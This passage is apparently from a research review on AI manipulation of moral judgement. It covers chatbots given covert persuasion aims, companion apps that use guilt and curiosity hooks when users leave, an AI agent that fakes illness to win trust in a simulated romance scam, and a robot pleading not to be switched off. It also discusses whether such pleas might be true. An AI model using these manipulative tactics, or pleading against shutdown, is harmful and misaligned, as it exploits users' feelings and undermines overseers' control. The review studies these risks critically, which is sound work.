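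The researchers told the models to write attacks on defence agencies, so these figures can't show which values the models would choose to appeal to on their own. Reports about the armed forces naturally contain words about protection, loyalty and command, and the researchers had no attacks by human writers for comparison. Word lists are also a crude way to identify foundations. When Cheng and colleagues compared several lists with human judgements of tweets, the best one gave the right foundation about 55% of the time.

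The results do show that even fairly small models could write moral attacks in many styles on request. All three models are now old, and current ones write far better. To find out whether a system exploits particular intuitions, researchers would need to give it a goal without naming a technique, vary the information it has about the audience, and see whether its moral language changes.

### Honest uses of the same levers

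Charities often appeal to guilt and compassion, and many of these appeals seem acceptable. If a child is hungry and a donation would help, sympathy draws the reader's attention to a good reason to give. The same appeal would be deceptive if the child didn't exist or the money went elsewhere.

Each of these intuitions can also be appealed to honestly. Outrage at a real injustice can lead people to stop it. An argument from patriotism is honest if the policy would benefit the country, even if the speaker cares more about something else, as long as they don't pretend otherwise. Telling someone they weren't to blame for an accident can relieve guilt they have no reason to feel, whereas the engineer with the safety fault has good reason to hesitate.

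Klenk's point about the truthful sales system also applies to some charities. Czech advises fundraisers to test appeals on different groups of donors instead of using whichever version does best on average. A charity that followed this advice would select its messages for their effect, so on Klenk's view it could be manipulating its donors even if every message were true. Most people would probably judge the charity more leniently than the sales system if the charity considered only truthful appeals.

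Honest fundraisers may not lose much by limiting themselves in this way. According to Lake, the methods that held up best in repeat studies were practical ones, such as asking people directly and matching their donations. Donors also gave more when less of the money went on overheads, or when their gift was likely to push a campaign past its target. These methods don't depend on exaggerating anyone's suffering, and some give donors a better reason to give.

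Even a truthful appeal can misdirect compassion. When a toddler known as Baby Jessica fell into a well in Texas in 1987, the public sent more than $700,000. Small and colleagues argue that concentrating so much money on one victim is inefficient, because it could often do more good if spread among many. The donors couldn't learn from one child's true story where else their money might have helped.

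## Experiments in which chatbots changed moral judgements

In the research on guilt, compassion and outrage, people wrote almost all the appeals, and readers usually could not reply. Since ChatGPT's release in late 2022, researchers have tested whether advice from a chatbot or a conversation with one changes what people judge to be right. It often does, at least for the length of an experiment. It is harder to tell whether people accepted an argument, were glad to leave a hard decision to the chatbot, or had an intuition exploited.

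### Moral advice with and without reasons

Two weeks after ChatGPT's release, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl asked it several times whether it would be right to sacrifice one person to save five (*ChatGPT’s inconsistent moral advice influences users’ judgment*, 2023). It sometimes argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against. They then showed each American participant one of these answers and asked them to judge one of two versions of the trolley problem. In the "switch" version, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. In the "bridge" version, someone can stop the trolley by pushing a large stranger into its path. Most people approve of diverting the trolley but not of pushing the stranger.

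The advice influenced judgements in both versions. In the bridge version, 63% of those who read ChatGPT's argument for pushing the stranger judged the act right, compared with 25% of those who read its argument against. The effect was about as large when the researchers attributed the same text to a "moral advisor".

These results cover only 767 of the 1,851 people who took part. As planned, the researchers left out anyone who couldn't say afterwards who had advised them and what the advice was. People who remember advice are probably more likely to have used it, so the effect on everyone who read it may be smaller.

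Two years later, the same team reported a test of whether it was ChatGPT's arguments that had changed people's judgements. In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2025), 1,269 people judged the bridge version after reading advice that either included an argument or gave only the recommendation. The table shows how many thought it right to push the stranger.

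| Named adviser | Recommendation | With an argument | Without an argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Push | 70% | 77% |
| ChatGPT | Don't push | 27% | 23% |
| Moral advisor | Push | 75% | 78% |
| Moral advisor | Don't push | 18% | 19% |

The arguments made no significant difference, which agrees with what Landes and colleagues found about good reasons. Krügel and colleagues think people find moral dilemmas unpleasant and welcome any advice that gets them out of one. They also think people justify following the advice afterwards, much as in Haidt's model. Those who followed ChatGPT considered it less of a moral authority than others considered the moral advisor, but they rated the same advice as more plausible.

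The evidence for this second step is weak because the comparison includes only people who followed the advice. People who follow a chatbot they don't see as an authority may be those who already found its advice plausible. The finding that arguments had no effect also doesn't show that people ignored reasons, because anyone who reads that it is right to push the stranger can work out that this would save five lives and end one.

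*Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024) provides some support for the idea that people want relief from a hard choice. Across two studies with 1,925 people, ChatGPT's advice influenced decisions about as much as an expert's did. People who were more afraid of being wrong were easier to influence, but trust in AI made no difference. People were harder to influence on some decisions, particularly those based on negative emotions.

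### Advice that encourages cheating

Leib, Köbis and colleagues (2023), in *Corrupted by Algorithms?*, tested advice about a choice that involved real money, unlike judgements about an imaginary trolley. They asked 1,817 people to roll a die in private and report the number. Each point was worth £0.50, and the researchers paid a randomly chosen tenth of the participants. They couldn't tell whether any one person had lied, but honest reports would average about 3.5.

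Before reporting, most participants read advice that encouraged either honesty or dishonesty. Other people had written some of it, and GPT-J, an early open language model, had generated the rest.

| What participants read | Average report | Share reporting a six |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 3.98 | 21% |
| AI advice encouraging honesty | 4.00 | 22% |
| AI advice encouraging dishonesty | 4.59 | 32% |

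Advice written by people had similar effects, and it made no difference whether participants knew when advice came from an AI. Some participants lied even without advice, so advice to be honest could have reduced lying, but it didn't. Advice changed behaviour only when it recommended what earned participants more money.

The dishonest advice may have worked by making false reporting seem more acceptable. Participants who read it rated false reporting as more justifiable than those who read the honest advice did (41 versus 28 on a scale from 0 to 100), and they also thought it was more common. When Leib and colleagues accounted for ratings like these, the estimated effect of the dishonest advice fell by about a third. But participants gave the ratings after reporting their rolls, so some may have been excusing what they had just done.

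This is better evidence that other people's words can lead someone to do wrong than most research on moral disengagement offers. It fits some of the excuses Bandura describes better than others. For example, participants held themselves mostly responsible for their reports, so they don't seem to have shifted the blame to the adviser.

### A chatbot with a hidden aim

The advice in those experiments was a fixed text. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested live conversations with a chatbot that had a hidden aim. In the study, 53 young adults in Hong Kong rated eight cases from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). In one case, a manager promotes a relative who performs poorly. After rating each case, participants talked to a chatbot for five minutes and rated the case again. Two weeks later, 47 of them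 rated all the cases a third time.

The chatbot discussed four of the cases with the person and tried to change their rating of each without saying so. It tried to lower first ratings above 5 and raise those below 5. If the first rating was exactly 5, it chose the direction at random. For the other four cases, a second chatbot talked about unrelated topics, such as whether the person preferred cats or dogs.

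The persuasive chatbot was instructed to use reasons instead of guilt. To make someone stricter, it could bring up foreseeable harm or better alternatives, and to make someone more lenient, it could mention the pressure on the wrongdoer or the chance of putting things right.

| Conversation | First rating | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for a stricter view (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
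| Chatbot argued for a more lenient view (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Unrelated topic (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

Teng and colleagues conclude that brief conversations with a chatbot changed people's moral values, and that the effect lasted and grew over two weeks. Their results support an immediate effect on ratings, but the evidence that it lasted is weaker, and there is no good evidence that it grew.

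One problem is regression to the mean. An unusually high rating is often partly due to chance, such as a bad mood or a misreading of the case. The same person will probably give a lower rating next time, and someone whose first rating was unusually low will probably give a higher one. The chatbot always pushed ratings in the direction they would tend to drift anyway. The unrelated chats don't reveal this drift because they combined high and low first ratings that averaged close to the midpoint, so opposite movements could cancel out.

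The researchers addressed this in a supplementary analysis by comparing the persuaded ratings with control ratings that had started on the same side of 5. Just after the conversations, only the persuaded ratings had changed significantly. This is good evidence of an immediate effect, although the result for leniency was barely statistically significant (p = 0.045).

Over the next two weeks, however, control ratings that had started high fell significantly, and those that had started low tended to rise. Regression to the mean may have taken longer to appear because people still remembered their first answers after five minutes. To show a lasting effect, the researchers would need to compare the total change from first rating to last between the persuaded cases and the matched controls. They tested only the change from just after the conversation to two weeks later.

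The claim that the effect grew seems to come from a calculation error. When the same people are scored twice, one standard effect size is the test statistic t divided by the square root of the number of people. Teng and colleagues report t = 3.514 for 51 people on their overall measure of persuasion just after the conversations. This gives an effect size of 0.49, but they print 0.181. Two weeks later, t = 2.081 for 45 people gives 0.31, but they print 0.413. The effect therefore shrank, although the printed figures show it more than doubling.

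The figure of 0.413 matches the standard deviation of the differences, so the researchers may have copied the wrong number. The effect sizes for the two directions seem to have the same problem. After correction, the effect size for the shift towards strictness falls from about 0.79 to 0.65, while the one for leniency barely changes, from 0.61 to 0.64. The researchers' own tests found no significant change in either direction between the second and third ratings.

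A better experiment would choose the direction of persuasion at random for every case. Its control chatbot would discuss the same case without taking a side, which would show whether five minutes of thinking about it alone makes people's judgements less extreme.

The shift in ratings may also have had few consequences. Participants rated how much punishment each wrongdoer deserved, and the chatbot's overall effect on those ratings was small and was gone two weeks later.

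### Whether people noticed the influence

Teng and colleagues say that participants were unaware of the persuasion, because they rated the two chatbots as about equally likeable and convincing. But neither rating measured whether participants had noticed an attempt to persuade them. They could have liked a chatbot while knowing what it was trying to get them to believe.

In the first trolley experiment, Krügel and colleagues asked people whether they would have made the same judgement without the advice, and 80% said yes. The researchers had assigned the advice at random, so the judgements people said they would have made on their own should have been similar whichever advice they had read. Those judgements still differed in the direction of the advice. People therefore underestimated how much it had influenced them.

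Participants also tended to think others were easier to sway, since only 67% said the others would have made the same judgement without advice. This shows people can misjudge a chatbot's influence even when they know they are reading its advice. It doesn't show whether they would notice a hidden aim, because the researchers hadn't given ChatGPT one.

### Arguing from rules or from outcomes

In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned people to one of two chatbots, so regression to the mean should have affected both groups alike. One chatbot argued from moral rules (deontology) and the other from what would do the most good overall (utilitarianism). In the first study, 124 people judged 20 dilemmas alone. A week later they discussed each dilemma with their chatbot and judged it again, and two weeks after that they judged the dilemmas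 alone again.

Someone who agrees to harm one person to save several may care a great deal about outcomes, or may simply not mind harming people. The researchers used a method called process dissociation to separate these possibilities. In ten of the dilemmas, the harm brings a greater benefit, so rules and outcomes point in opposite directions. In the other ten, the benefit isn't worth the harm, so both count against it. The method gives each person two scores:

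outcome score = share of harms rejected when not worthwhile − share rejected when worthwhile

rule score = share of harms rejected when worthwhile ÷ (1 − outcome score)

For example, if someone rejects 90% of the harms that aren't worthwhile and 40% of those that are, their outcome score is 0.5 and their rule score is 0.8.

The two groups had similar scores at the start. After the discussions, people who had talked to the rule-based chatbot had rule scores 0.90 standard deviations higher than the other group. People who had talked to the outcome-based chatbot had outcome scores 0.98 standard deviations higher. Two weeks later, the differences had fallen to 0.53 and 0.73.

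These figures compare the two chatbots with each other, because the first study had no group without a chatbot. The second study, with 274 Americans, included a group who judged the dilemmas alone. Compared with that group, people with the rule-based chatbot had rule scores 0.77 standard deviations higher, and people with the outcome-based chatbot had outcome scores 0.67 standard deviations higher. The second study had no follow-up, so the evidence that the effects lasted comes only from the first study.

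Together, the two studies provide stronger evidence that a chatbot can change moral judgements for at least two weeks than Teng and colleagues' experiment does. Lyu and colleagues infer that participants internalised the chatbots' principles. But participants had discussed the same 20 dilemmas that the researchers used to measure their views, so they may just have remembered the chatbots' verdicts.

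Simply copying those verdicts could produce nearly the same scores. The table shows what the formulas give for the person in the example above if the rule-based chatbot rejects every harm, the outcome-based one rejects only harms that aren't worthwhile, and the person copies the chatbot on half of the dilemmas of each kind.

| | Rejects harms that aren't worthwhile | Rejects worthwhile harms | Outcome score | Rule score |
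|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before talking to a chatbot | 90% | 40% | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| After copying the rule-based chatbot | 95% | 70% | 0.25 | 0.93 |
| After copying the outcome-based chatbot | 95% | 20% | 0.75 | 0.80 |

In the second study, people who used the rule-based chatbot had higher rule scores and lower outcome scores than people who judged alone, while people who used the outcome-based chatbot had higher outcome scores and similar rule scores. Testing people on new dilemmas would help show whether they had adopted a principle or only a set of answers.

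Lyu and colleagues looked for effects beyond the dilemmas by asking about 11 proposed policies, including abortion rights, gun restrictions and the torture of terrorists. They estimate that the rule-based chatbot, by raising people's rule scores, made them less willing to vote for each policy. The estimated effect was largest for abortion rights, at half a point on a seven-point scale. They found no such effect for the outcome-based chatbot.

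These estimates are indirect. The chatbot raised rule scores in the experiment, but the link between rule scores and policy views is only a correlation. Lyu and colleagues think that people who care about rules prefer not to endorse changes that might violate a moral value. Another possibility is that some people tend to say no, which would lead them to reject more actions, raising their rule scores, and also to reject more policies.

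### Hidden incentives in everyday advice

*The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) studied how chatbots with covert goals influence people. A company that gives its chatbot such a goal would probably care more about sales than about users' answers to trolley problems. The team, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Carnegie Mellon University, had 1,035 people in the United States and Britain ask GPT-4o for everyday advice, such as whether to start investing. Before and after the conversation, participants rated a related belief from 0 to 100, for example that investing more money is generally beneficial even when the risk is high.

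In four of the six versions of the experiment, the researchers gave the model a hidden incentive that was either harmful or beneficial to the user. They call this difference the incentive's "morality", but the study didn't measure moral judgements. For each reply, the model could use one of three randomly selected tactics or none. The full list included guilt, pity, moral outrage, flattery and false urgency. In the other two versions, the model gave balanced advice.

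Participants' beliefs moved by about 16 points on average, counting changes in either direction. A harmful incentive roughly doubled the odds that someone would move towards the harmful belief. The researchers didn't check whether these changes lasted.

Shen and colleagues also applied existing methods for detecting manipulation to the conversations. The detected tactics were almost unrelated to how much people's beliefs changed, and a general rating of persuasiveness was only weakly correlated with it (0.14). These results can't establish that guilt and similar tactics don't matter, because the main analysis counted a move away from the model's goal the same as a move towards it. Tactics were also hard to identify, and two trained annotators chose the same label for only 55% of the replies they checked. No group talked to a model that had a hidden incentive but no tactics to choose from.

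The researchers then asked four language models to predict each person's final rating from the conversation and the first rating. The correlation between predicted and actual changes ranged from 0.38 to 0.46. Adding a profile of the person, including personality and moral values, didn't consistently improve the predictions. This is some evidence that a model can't easily use a person's moral profile to work out what will persuade them, although today's models are much more capable than the four in the study.

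### Accepted arguments and exploited intuitions

If people are accepting a chatbot's arguments, good arguments should persuade them more than bad ones, and they should apply what they learned to new cases. If the chatbot is instead exploiting an intuition, a cue should change their judgements even when it gives them no good reason to, as when someone pities a victim who doesn't exist. None of these experiments tested a moral feeling in this way.

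The immediate changes that Teng and colleagues found look most like people accepting arguments, because the chatbot was instructed to focus on relevant considerations such as harm and the wrongdoer's situation. Lyu and colleagues' chatbots also offered arguments. But neither team tested a chatbot that gave a verdict without reasons, and in the trolley experiments a recommendation without reasons influenced people just as much as one with reasons. Some of the change could therefore be deference. Deferring to a reliable adviser can be sensible, but ChatGPT had given opposite answers to the same question, so people in the trolley experiments were deferring to whichever answer they happened to see.

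The cheating experiment comes closest to showing that a moral intuition was exploited. The dishonest advice made lying seem more acceptable, even though participants already knew the rules and what they could earn. But the money gave them a motive to lie, and the advice may only have removed a reason not to lie.

On some definitions, a person who accepts an argument may still have been manipulated. Klenk would probably say that Teng and colleagues' chatbot manipulated people even when its points were sound, because it chose its side based on each person's first rating and not on the strength of the reasons.

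## Guilt, attachment and trust in conversations with AI

Companion apps are a more direct test of whether a machine can exploit moral feelings, because their characters ask users to feel sympathy for them, often when a user says goodbye.

De Freitas and colleagues first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. They found farewells in 23% of conversations with Cleverbot, an older chatbot, and in about 12% of those with Flourish and with a GPT-4 companion from an earlier study. Farewells were more common in longer conversations, passing 50% in some groups of long ones. An app can therefore often detect that a user is about to leave and adapt its reply.

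### How companion apps reply to a goodbye

Researchers audited 1,200 farewells to six apps. In each conversation, GPT-4o played the user for four exchanges, then the user's side sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". Two of the researchers classified the app's reply. Flourish never used manipulative tactics. The other five apps used them in response to 37.4% of farewells: 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai.

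The most common tactic, used in 34% of the manipulative replies, was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Another 21% implied that leaving would hurt the character. These replies come closest to guilt appeals, and they made up about 8% of all replies from the five apps. In the other manipulative replies, the character pressed the user for an answer, hinted at something the user would miss, described physically holding the user back, or ignored the goodbye.

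Real users who have talked to a character for months may get different replies than a simulated user gets after four exchanges. The audit also doesn't show why the apps replied as they did, and De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether developers asked for these replies or training produced them. On Character.ai, users create the characters, so some clinging replies may come from a user's idea of a jealous partner. On Pepp and colleagues' account, such replies might not be manipulative, because their effect on users wouldn't be why the apps produce them.

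### What kept people talking

The experiment with Jessie tested five of the tactics on 1,161 people. Each participant picked one of three ready-made farewells, got a randomly assigned reply, and could then end the conversation with a button or carry on for up to ten minutes. The last column of the table comes from a separate study, in which other people read the replies and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

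| Jessie's reply | Messages sent after the goodbye | Seconds spent after the goodbye | Intention to stop using the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye (control) | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Curiosity hook: "before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Restraint: grabs the user by the arm | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Pressure to respond: "You're just going to leave?" | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
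| Leaving too soon: "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Guilt appeal: "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

All five tactics kept people longer than the neutral goodbye did, but the guilt appeal had the smallest effect. On average, it produced less than one extra message per person.

Some of these effects may have little to do with emotion. The neutral goodbye closed the conversation, while the other replies asked a question, made a demand or announced that there was more to come. A better control would have been an ordinary question, such as what the person was doing that evening. The participants also said goodbye because the researchers had told them to, so those who stayed weren't necessarily giving up other plans.

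After the conversation, participants rated how angry, curious and guilty Jessie's reply made them feel, and how much they had expected to enjoy continuing. Curiosity explained part of the hook's effect on messages, words and time. Anger explained part of the increase in messages and words for every tactic, but not the extra time, which fits people sending a quick rebuke and leaving. Guilt and enjoyment explained none of the effects. The researchers could randomly assign replies but not feelings, so the evidence about which feelings mattered is weaker than the evidence that the replies worked.

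Many people were polite even to a chatbot that behaved badly. The researchers read 250 conversations in which participants had written back, 50 for each tactic. About 75% of these participants repeated that they were leaving, and 43% answered courteously. When Jessie expressed fear of being left alone again, one participant reassured the chatbot, "You have been more than enough". Another, whom Jessie had grabbed by the arm, suggested meeting again "after 8:00 pm EST".

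This politeness makes the result about guilt harder to interpret. People who reply kindly to avoid feeling guilty about leaving may never feel guilty, so they would report little guilt even if the prospect of it had kept them in the chat. Some may also be embarrassed to admit feeling guilty towards a program. The experiment is good evidence that the guilt people reported didn't keep them talking, but a sense of obligation, which the researchers didn't measure, could have.

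### What the tactics might cost a company

In the study behind the table's last column, 1,137 people imagined using an app from a fictional company and read a single exchange. Those who read "I need you!" were more inclined than the control group to stop using the app, to warn others about it (an average rating of 62 out of 100, compared with 35) and to think that the company deserved to be sued (31, compared with 17). The curiosity hook didn't significantly raise any of these ratings, but people found it more manipulative than a neutral goodbye.

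People's intentions about an imaginary app may not match what they would do with a character they liked. If the results carry over, companies would have a reason to avoid guilt appeals, which risk losing customers, but not curiosity hooks, which kept people talking longest. A system trained only to maximise time in the app should then learn to use hooks instead of guilt. In the audit, however, 21% of manipulative replies were about hurting the character and 16% were hooks. Perhaps nobody had optimised these apps very carefully, or their regular users like needy characters more than the participants did.

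### Whether a longer relationship would make guilt work

In another experiment, with 1,160 people, De Freitas and colleagues found that the curiosity hook worked equally well after five minutes of conversation and after fifteen. This doesn't settle whether guilt works better in a closer relationship, because they didn't test a guilt appeal in that experiment and a fifteen-minute conversation is hardly a relationship.

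*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence about longer relationships with AI. In this four-week trial, researchers at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute asked 2,028 British adults to talk to a version of Meta's Llama-3.1-70B for five to ten minutes every weekday. They added a fixed pattern, called a steering vector, to the model's internal numbers, which made it seek a relationship or avoid one, depending on the vector's strength and direction. The relationship-seeking versions joked, expressed emotions, claimed to have had experiences and took an interest in the user, while the others were formal and cold. Each person used one of five versions throughout and discussed either personal matters or British politics.

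In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking models 11 points more engaging than the colder models on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Sadness at the end of conversations was about 6 points higher with the relationship-seeking models, and it rose in every group, by about 2 points a week on average. Most of the increase came in the last week, when people were about to lose daily access. Over the same month, people felt less and less understood by the models.

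At the end, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to their model, and 44% did. In a parallel study, 1,506 people talked to a model just once and returned a month later, and their odds of saying goodbye were about half as high. The researchers didn't randomly assign people to the two studies, so other differences may have contributed. On average, people were no more likely to say goodbye to a relationship-seeking model than to a cold one. Courtesy may therefore explain many of the goodbyes, as it seems to have with Jessie.

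*Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* (Gausen, 2025) describes the pattern of wanting more and enjoying less as addiction-like. Kirk and colleagues point out differences from addiction. A stronger dose usually makes addiction worse, but people became most attached to moderately relationship-seeking models, and the strongest version put them off. The relationship-seeking models also had no detectable effect on emotional or social health.

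The researchers classified 23% of participants as wanting the AI more while liking it less. About 25% would show that combination by chance if the two trends were unrelated and each was equally likely to rise or fall, so the comparison between groups is more informative. For every 23 people who used a relationship-seeking model instead of a relationship-avoiding one, about one additional person showed the pattern. Among people who also discussed personal matters, the figure was one in 11.

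Two changes during the trial might make a guilt appeal more effective. People became more attached, and those with relationship-seeking models ended up about 5 points more inclined to believe that AI systems really are conscious and have feelings. A single conversation had no such effect. Most participants still didn't think AI was conscious, and the models' manner was not good evidence that it was.

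But the study measured sadness, not guilt, and didn't test whether a plea could make people stay. Researchers could test whether attachment makes guilt appeals effective by running a similar month-long study and randomly assigning people to receive either a neutral goodbye or "Please don't leave, I need you!" at the end. Regular users of companion apps might react more strongly than either group of participants. De Freitas and colleagues mention that some Replika users described something like grief when the company removed the app's erotic role-play.

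### Trust in a simulated romance scam

Some criminals build attachment to exploit it. In a romance-baiting scam, they befriend someone by text for weeks or months, then persuade them to put money into a fake investment. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 145 people who had worked in such operations in Southeast Asia, most of them trafficked and forced to take part. Workers looked for targets who had money and seemed lonely or trusting, and dropped the rest. In one operation, about 87% of the staff found targets and built trust, mostly by following scripts, and senior staff then took over to get the money.

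All 34 insiders the researchers interviewed from late 2024 onwards said they used ChatGPT every day, mainly to translate, polish or draft messages. Schneier on Security's *LLM-Based Social Engineering Scams* (2026) describes a Cambodian network that OpenAI disrupted. Its members used ChatGPT while conducting long romantic conversations under false identities. The system doesn't need a goal of its own in these cases, because the criminals supply one and already disregard the victim's welfare.

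Gressel and colleagues tested whether an AI agent could build trust without human help. They told participants to expect a week of texting with two people, for at least 15 minutes a day with each. One of the two was really an agent that ran mainly on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It made typing errors, waited before replying and restarted conversations that had gone quiet. On the fourth day it pretended to be ill to evoke empathy, and on the fifth it mentioned helping a friend improve a productivity app. On the last day it asked the participant to download and review the app.

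The 22 people who finished the study reported more emotional trust in the AI than in the human partner, and sent it most of their messages. About 46% did what the AI asked, while 18% did what the human asked. One participant described the AI as "a very good listener". Another briefly suspected it was an AI because its answers were so caring, but believed its claim to be typing between work projects.

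The difference in compliance is less certain than it looks. Of the 22 people, about ten complied with the AI and four with the human. On a standard test for paired answers, that difference would be statistically significant only if all four who complied with the human also complied with the AI, which can't be determined from the percentages. The requests also differed. The human partner recommended a puzzle game under another pretext, while the AI asked for an opinion on an app that its character had worked on, which would feel more like a favour to a friend.

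According to the paper, the human partners were university staff with six hours of training, although WIRED's *AI Scammers Are Better at Building Trust Than Humans* (2026) calls the human partner an expert in romance scams. The researchers expect real scammers to do better. Installing a harmless app is also a much smaller step than handing over savings. The study is good evidence that an AI could pass as a caring friend for a week, even with models that are now old, but weak evidence that it would take more money than a professional criminal.

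The study also can't isolate the effect of compassion. Both partners followed the same general plan for building trust, and the researchers didn't test a version of the AI without the pretended illness. Participants praised the AI's attention and kindness, which may have mattered more than sympathy for its troubles.

People may trust a chatbot that listens well because it seems to understand their feelings, even when they know it is artificial. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) varied how much a chatbot seemed to understand 57 people's feelings and how much it seemed to share them. Showing moderate rather than minimal understanding raised trust by about half a point on a seven-point scale. Seeming to share feelings made the chatbot appear more human but had no detectable effect on trust. In a separate group of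 58 people, competence raised trust far more, by about two points.

The participants were mostly young, and some of them discussed only biology or history, so the result may not apply to intimate friendships. If it does apply, a system loses little by lacking affective empathy, because it can earn trust through competence and cognitive empathy without claiming to feel anything.

The same attentiveness makes such scams hard to detect. Gressel and colleagues ran three commercial moderation tools on 250 invented romance-baiting conversations. The tools flagged a few, but always because of a harmless remark, such as friendly teasing that one tool misclassified as harassment. Each message looked like one from an ordinary friend, and the harm lay in the purpose of the whole conversation.

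### Pleas a machine makes for itself

A fake friend's claim to be ill can sway people who think they are talking to a human. *Do a robot’s social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching the robot off?* describes a 2018 experiment in which people knew they were dealing with a machine. Horstmann and colleagues had 85 people, nearly all students, spend about ten minutes with Nao, a small humanoid robot, planning a week of activities and answering its questions. A voice over a loudspeaker then told them they could switch it off if they liked. For about half of them, the robot protested, "No! Please do not switch me off!" and said it was scared it wouldn't "brighten up again".

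Of the 43 people who heard the plea, 13 left the robot on, compared with one of the 42 who didn't hear it. Those who switched it off despite the plea hesitated for 10 seconds on average, about twice as long as those who heard no plea. The researchers asked the 14 people who had left it on why they had done so. Eight said they felt sorry for it, and six said they hadn't wanted to act against its will. One wrote that he would have felt guilty.

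This is close to a clear example of exploiting a moral feeling. The researchers had scripted the fear and were controlling the robot from another room, so the plea gave people no good reason to think anything would suffer. It still changed what some of them did. But people lose nothing by leaving a robot on, and 70% of those who heard the plea switched it off anyway. Some of those who left it on gave reasons other than the plea, such as curiosity or fear of doing something wrong.

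The robot had been chatty with half of the participants, joking and talking about itself, and businesslike with the rest. People liked the chatty robot more, but they weren't significantly more likely to leave it on. They hesitated longest when the businesslike robot pleaded (14 seconds, against 6 when the chatty one did), perhaps because the outburst surprised them. Ten minutes was too short to build much of a relationship with either. Compassion may depend less on a relationship than guilt does, since people often pity strangers. A machine might therefore influence someone new more by claiming to be afraid than by claiming that the person is letting it down.

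People can react similarly when a machine makes no plea. In *It was Tragic* (2025), people associated the movement of an industrial robot shutting down with death. *Beyond the Uncanny Valley* (2025) reports reactions to people abusing robots, including the comment that it "felt wrong even if it isn't human". When the robot was humanoid, people tended to reason about what the abuse revealed about the abuser rather than what the robot might feel.

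### When a plea might be true

According to Fortune (2025), the Google engineer Blake Lemoine claimed in 2022 that the company's unreleased chatbot LaMDA was sentient, and said it had expressed a fear of being turned off. Google put him on leave and later dismissed him, saying it had found no evidence that LaMDA was conscious.

Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, thinks developers should prevent AI from claiming to have feelings. In *Seemingly conscious AI is coming* (2025), he argues that the illusion of consciousness is what matters in the near term, whether or not AI can really be conscious. He worries that people will believe in the illusion so strongly that they campaign for AI rights and even citizenship. He proposes that AI should not claim feelings such as shame, guilt or jealousy, and "must not trigger human empathy circuits by claiming it suffers" (as quoted in Simon Willison's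 Weblog, 2025).

The four-week trial supports part of this argument, because people's beliefs about AI consciousness shifted with the models' manner. The robot's plea shows that a claim of fear can change behaviour too. But Suleyman's rule might not remove people's sympathy. *The Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI* (2025) describes an experiment by Allen and Caviola in which participants could earn more money by harming an AI. On average they did so in only about 1.8 of three rounds, even though they didn't think it was sentient. Many said harming it was "just wrong" or a sign of bad character. A machine could therefore benefit from people's moral feelings without persuading anyone that it suffers.

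A more basic objection to the rule is that training every system never to plead against being switched off would suppress any true pleas along with the false ones. *The Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI* considers two possible mistakes, granting moral concern to systems that feel nothing and withholding it from systems that can suffer. If some AI systems have welfare, such a plea might be true, and it would give people a real reason to hesitate.

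Suleyman could reply that little would be lost, since a model's claims about suffering, like its answers to an empathy questionnaire, depend on its training. This is a strong reason not to take a companion app's plea at face value, especially when the company profits if the user stays. It doesn't show that the system has no welfare, because a model trained to deny suffering would deny it whether or not it suffered. Researchers would need evidence that doesn't depend on what developers have trained the model to say.

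A system might also be capable of suffering without caring about its user's welfare. Its plea could then be true and still manipulative on Klenk's view, if the system would have made the same plea whether or not it was suffering.

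## Whether emotional pressure works better than facts

Some people will spare a robot that pleads with them, but an indifferent system would plead only if pleading worked better than its other options. The main alternative is to offer facts that support one side. To compare the two, researchers need to measure both propensity and efficacy. Propensity is how often a system uses manipulative cues, identifiable tactics such as appeals to guilt or false urgency. Efficacy is how much the system changes people's beliefs or behaviour. A chatbot that constantly tries to make people feel guilty has a high propensity, but its efficacy is low if they ignore it.

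### A covert goal with and without manipulative cues

Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, measured both in nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro, a model from Google DeepMind, where the researchers work. The 10,101 participants lived in Britain, the United States and India. They considered a public policy, an investment or a health supplement, and gave their view on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one of three conditions:

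- Explicit steering: Gemini had a covert goal, such as winning support for the policy, and instructions to use manipulative cues.
- Non-explicit steering: Gemini had a covert goal but no instruction to use the cues. It also had instructions not to deceive people or invent misinformation.
- Control: participants read cards that favoured one side and didn't talk to an AI.

Afterwards, participants gave their view again and could act on it. In the policy studies they could sign a petition and donate part of a bonus, and in the investment studies they could stake a bonus on the mix of funds they had chosen. The researchers had invented the charities and funds, but participants learned this only at the end.

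Another language model checked Gemini's replies about policy for eight cues of manipulation, including appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, and maligning other people. At least one cue appeared in 30.3% of replies when Gemini was asked to manipulate (explicit steering) and in 8.8% when it was given only a covert goal (non-explicit steering). Asking for manipulation more than tripled the share of replies with cues, but it often made no difference to what people believed or did.

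| Topic | Gemini compared with the cards | Explicit compared with non-explicit steering |
|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Both versions changed more beliefs and won more support for petitions, but not more donations | No significant difference |
| Investment | Both versions changed more beliefs and led more people to stake their bonus | Explicit steering strengthened more existing beliefs |
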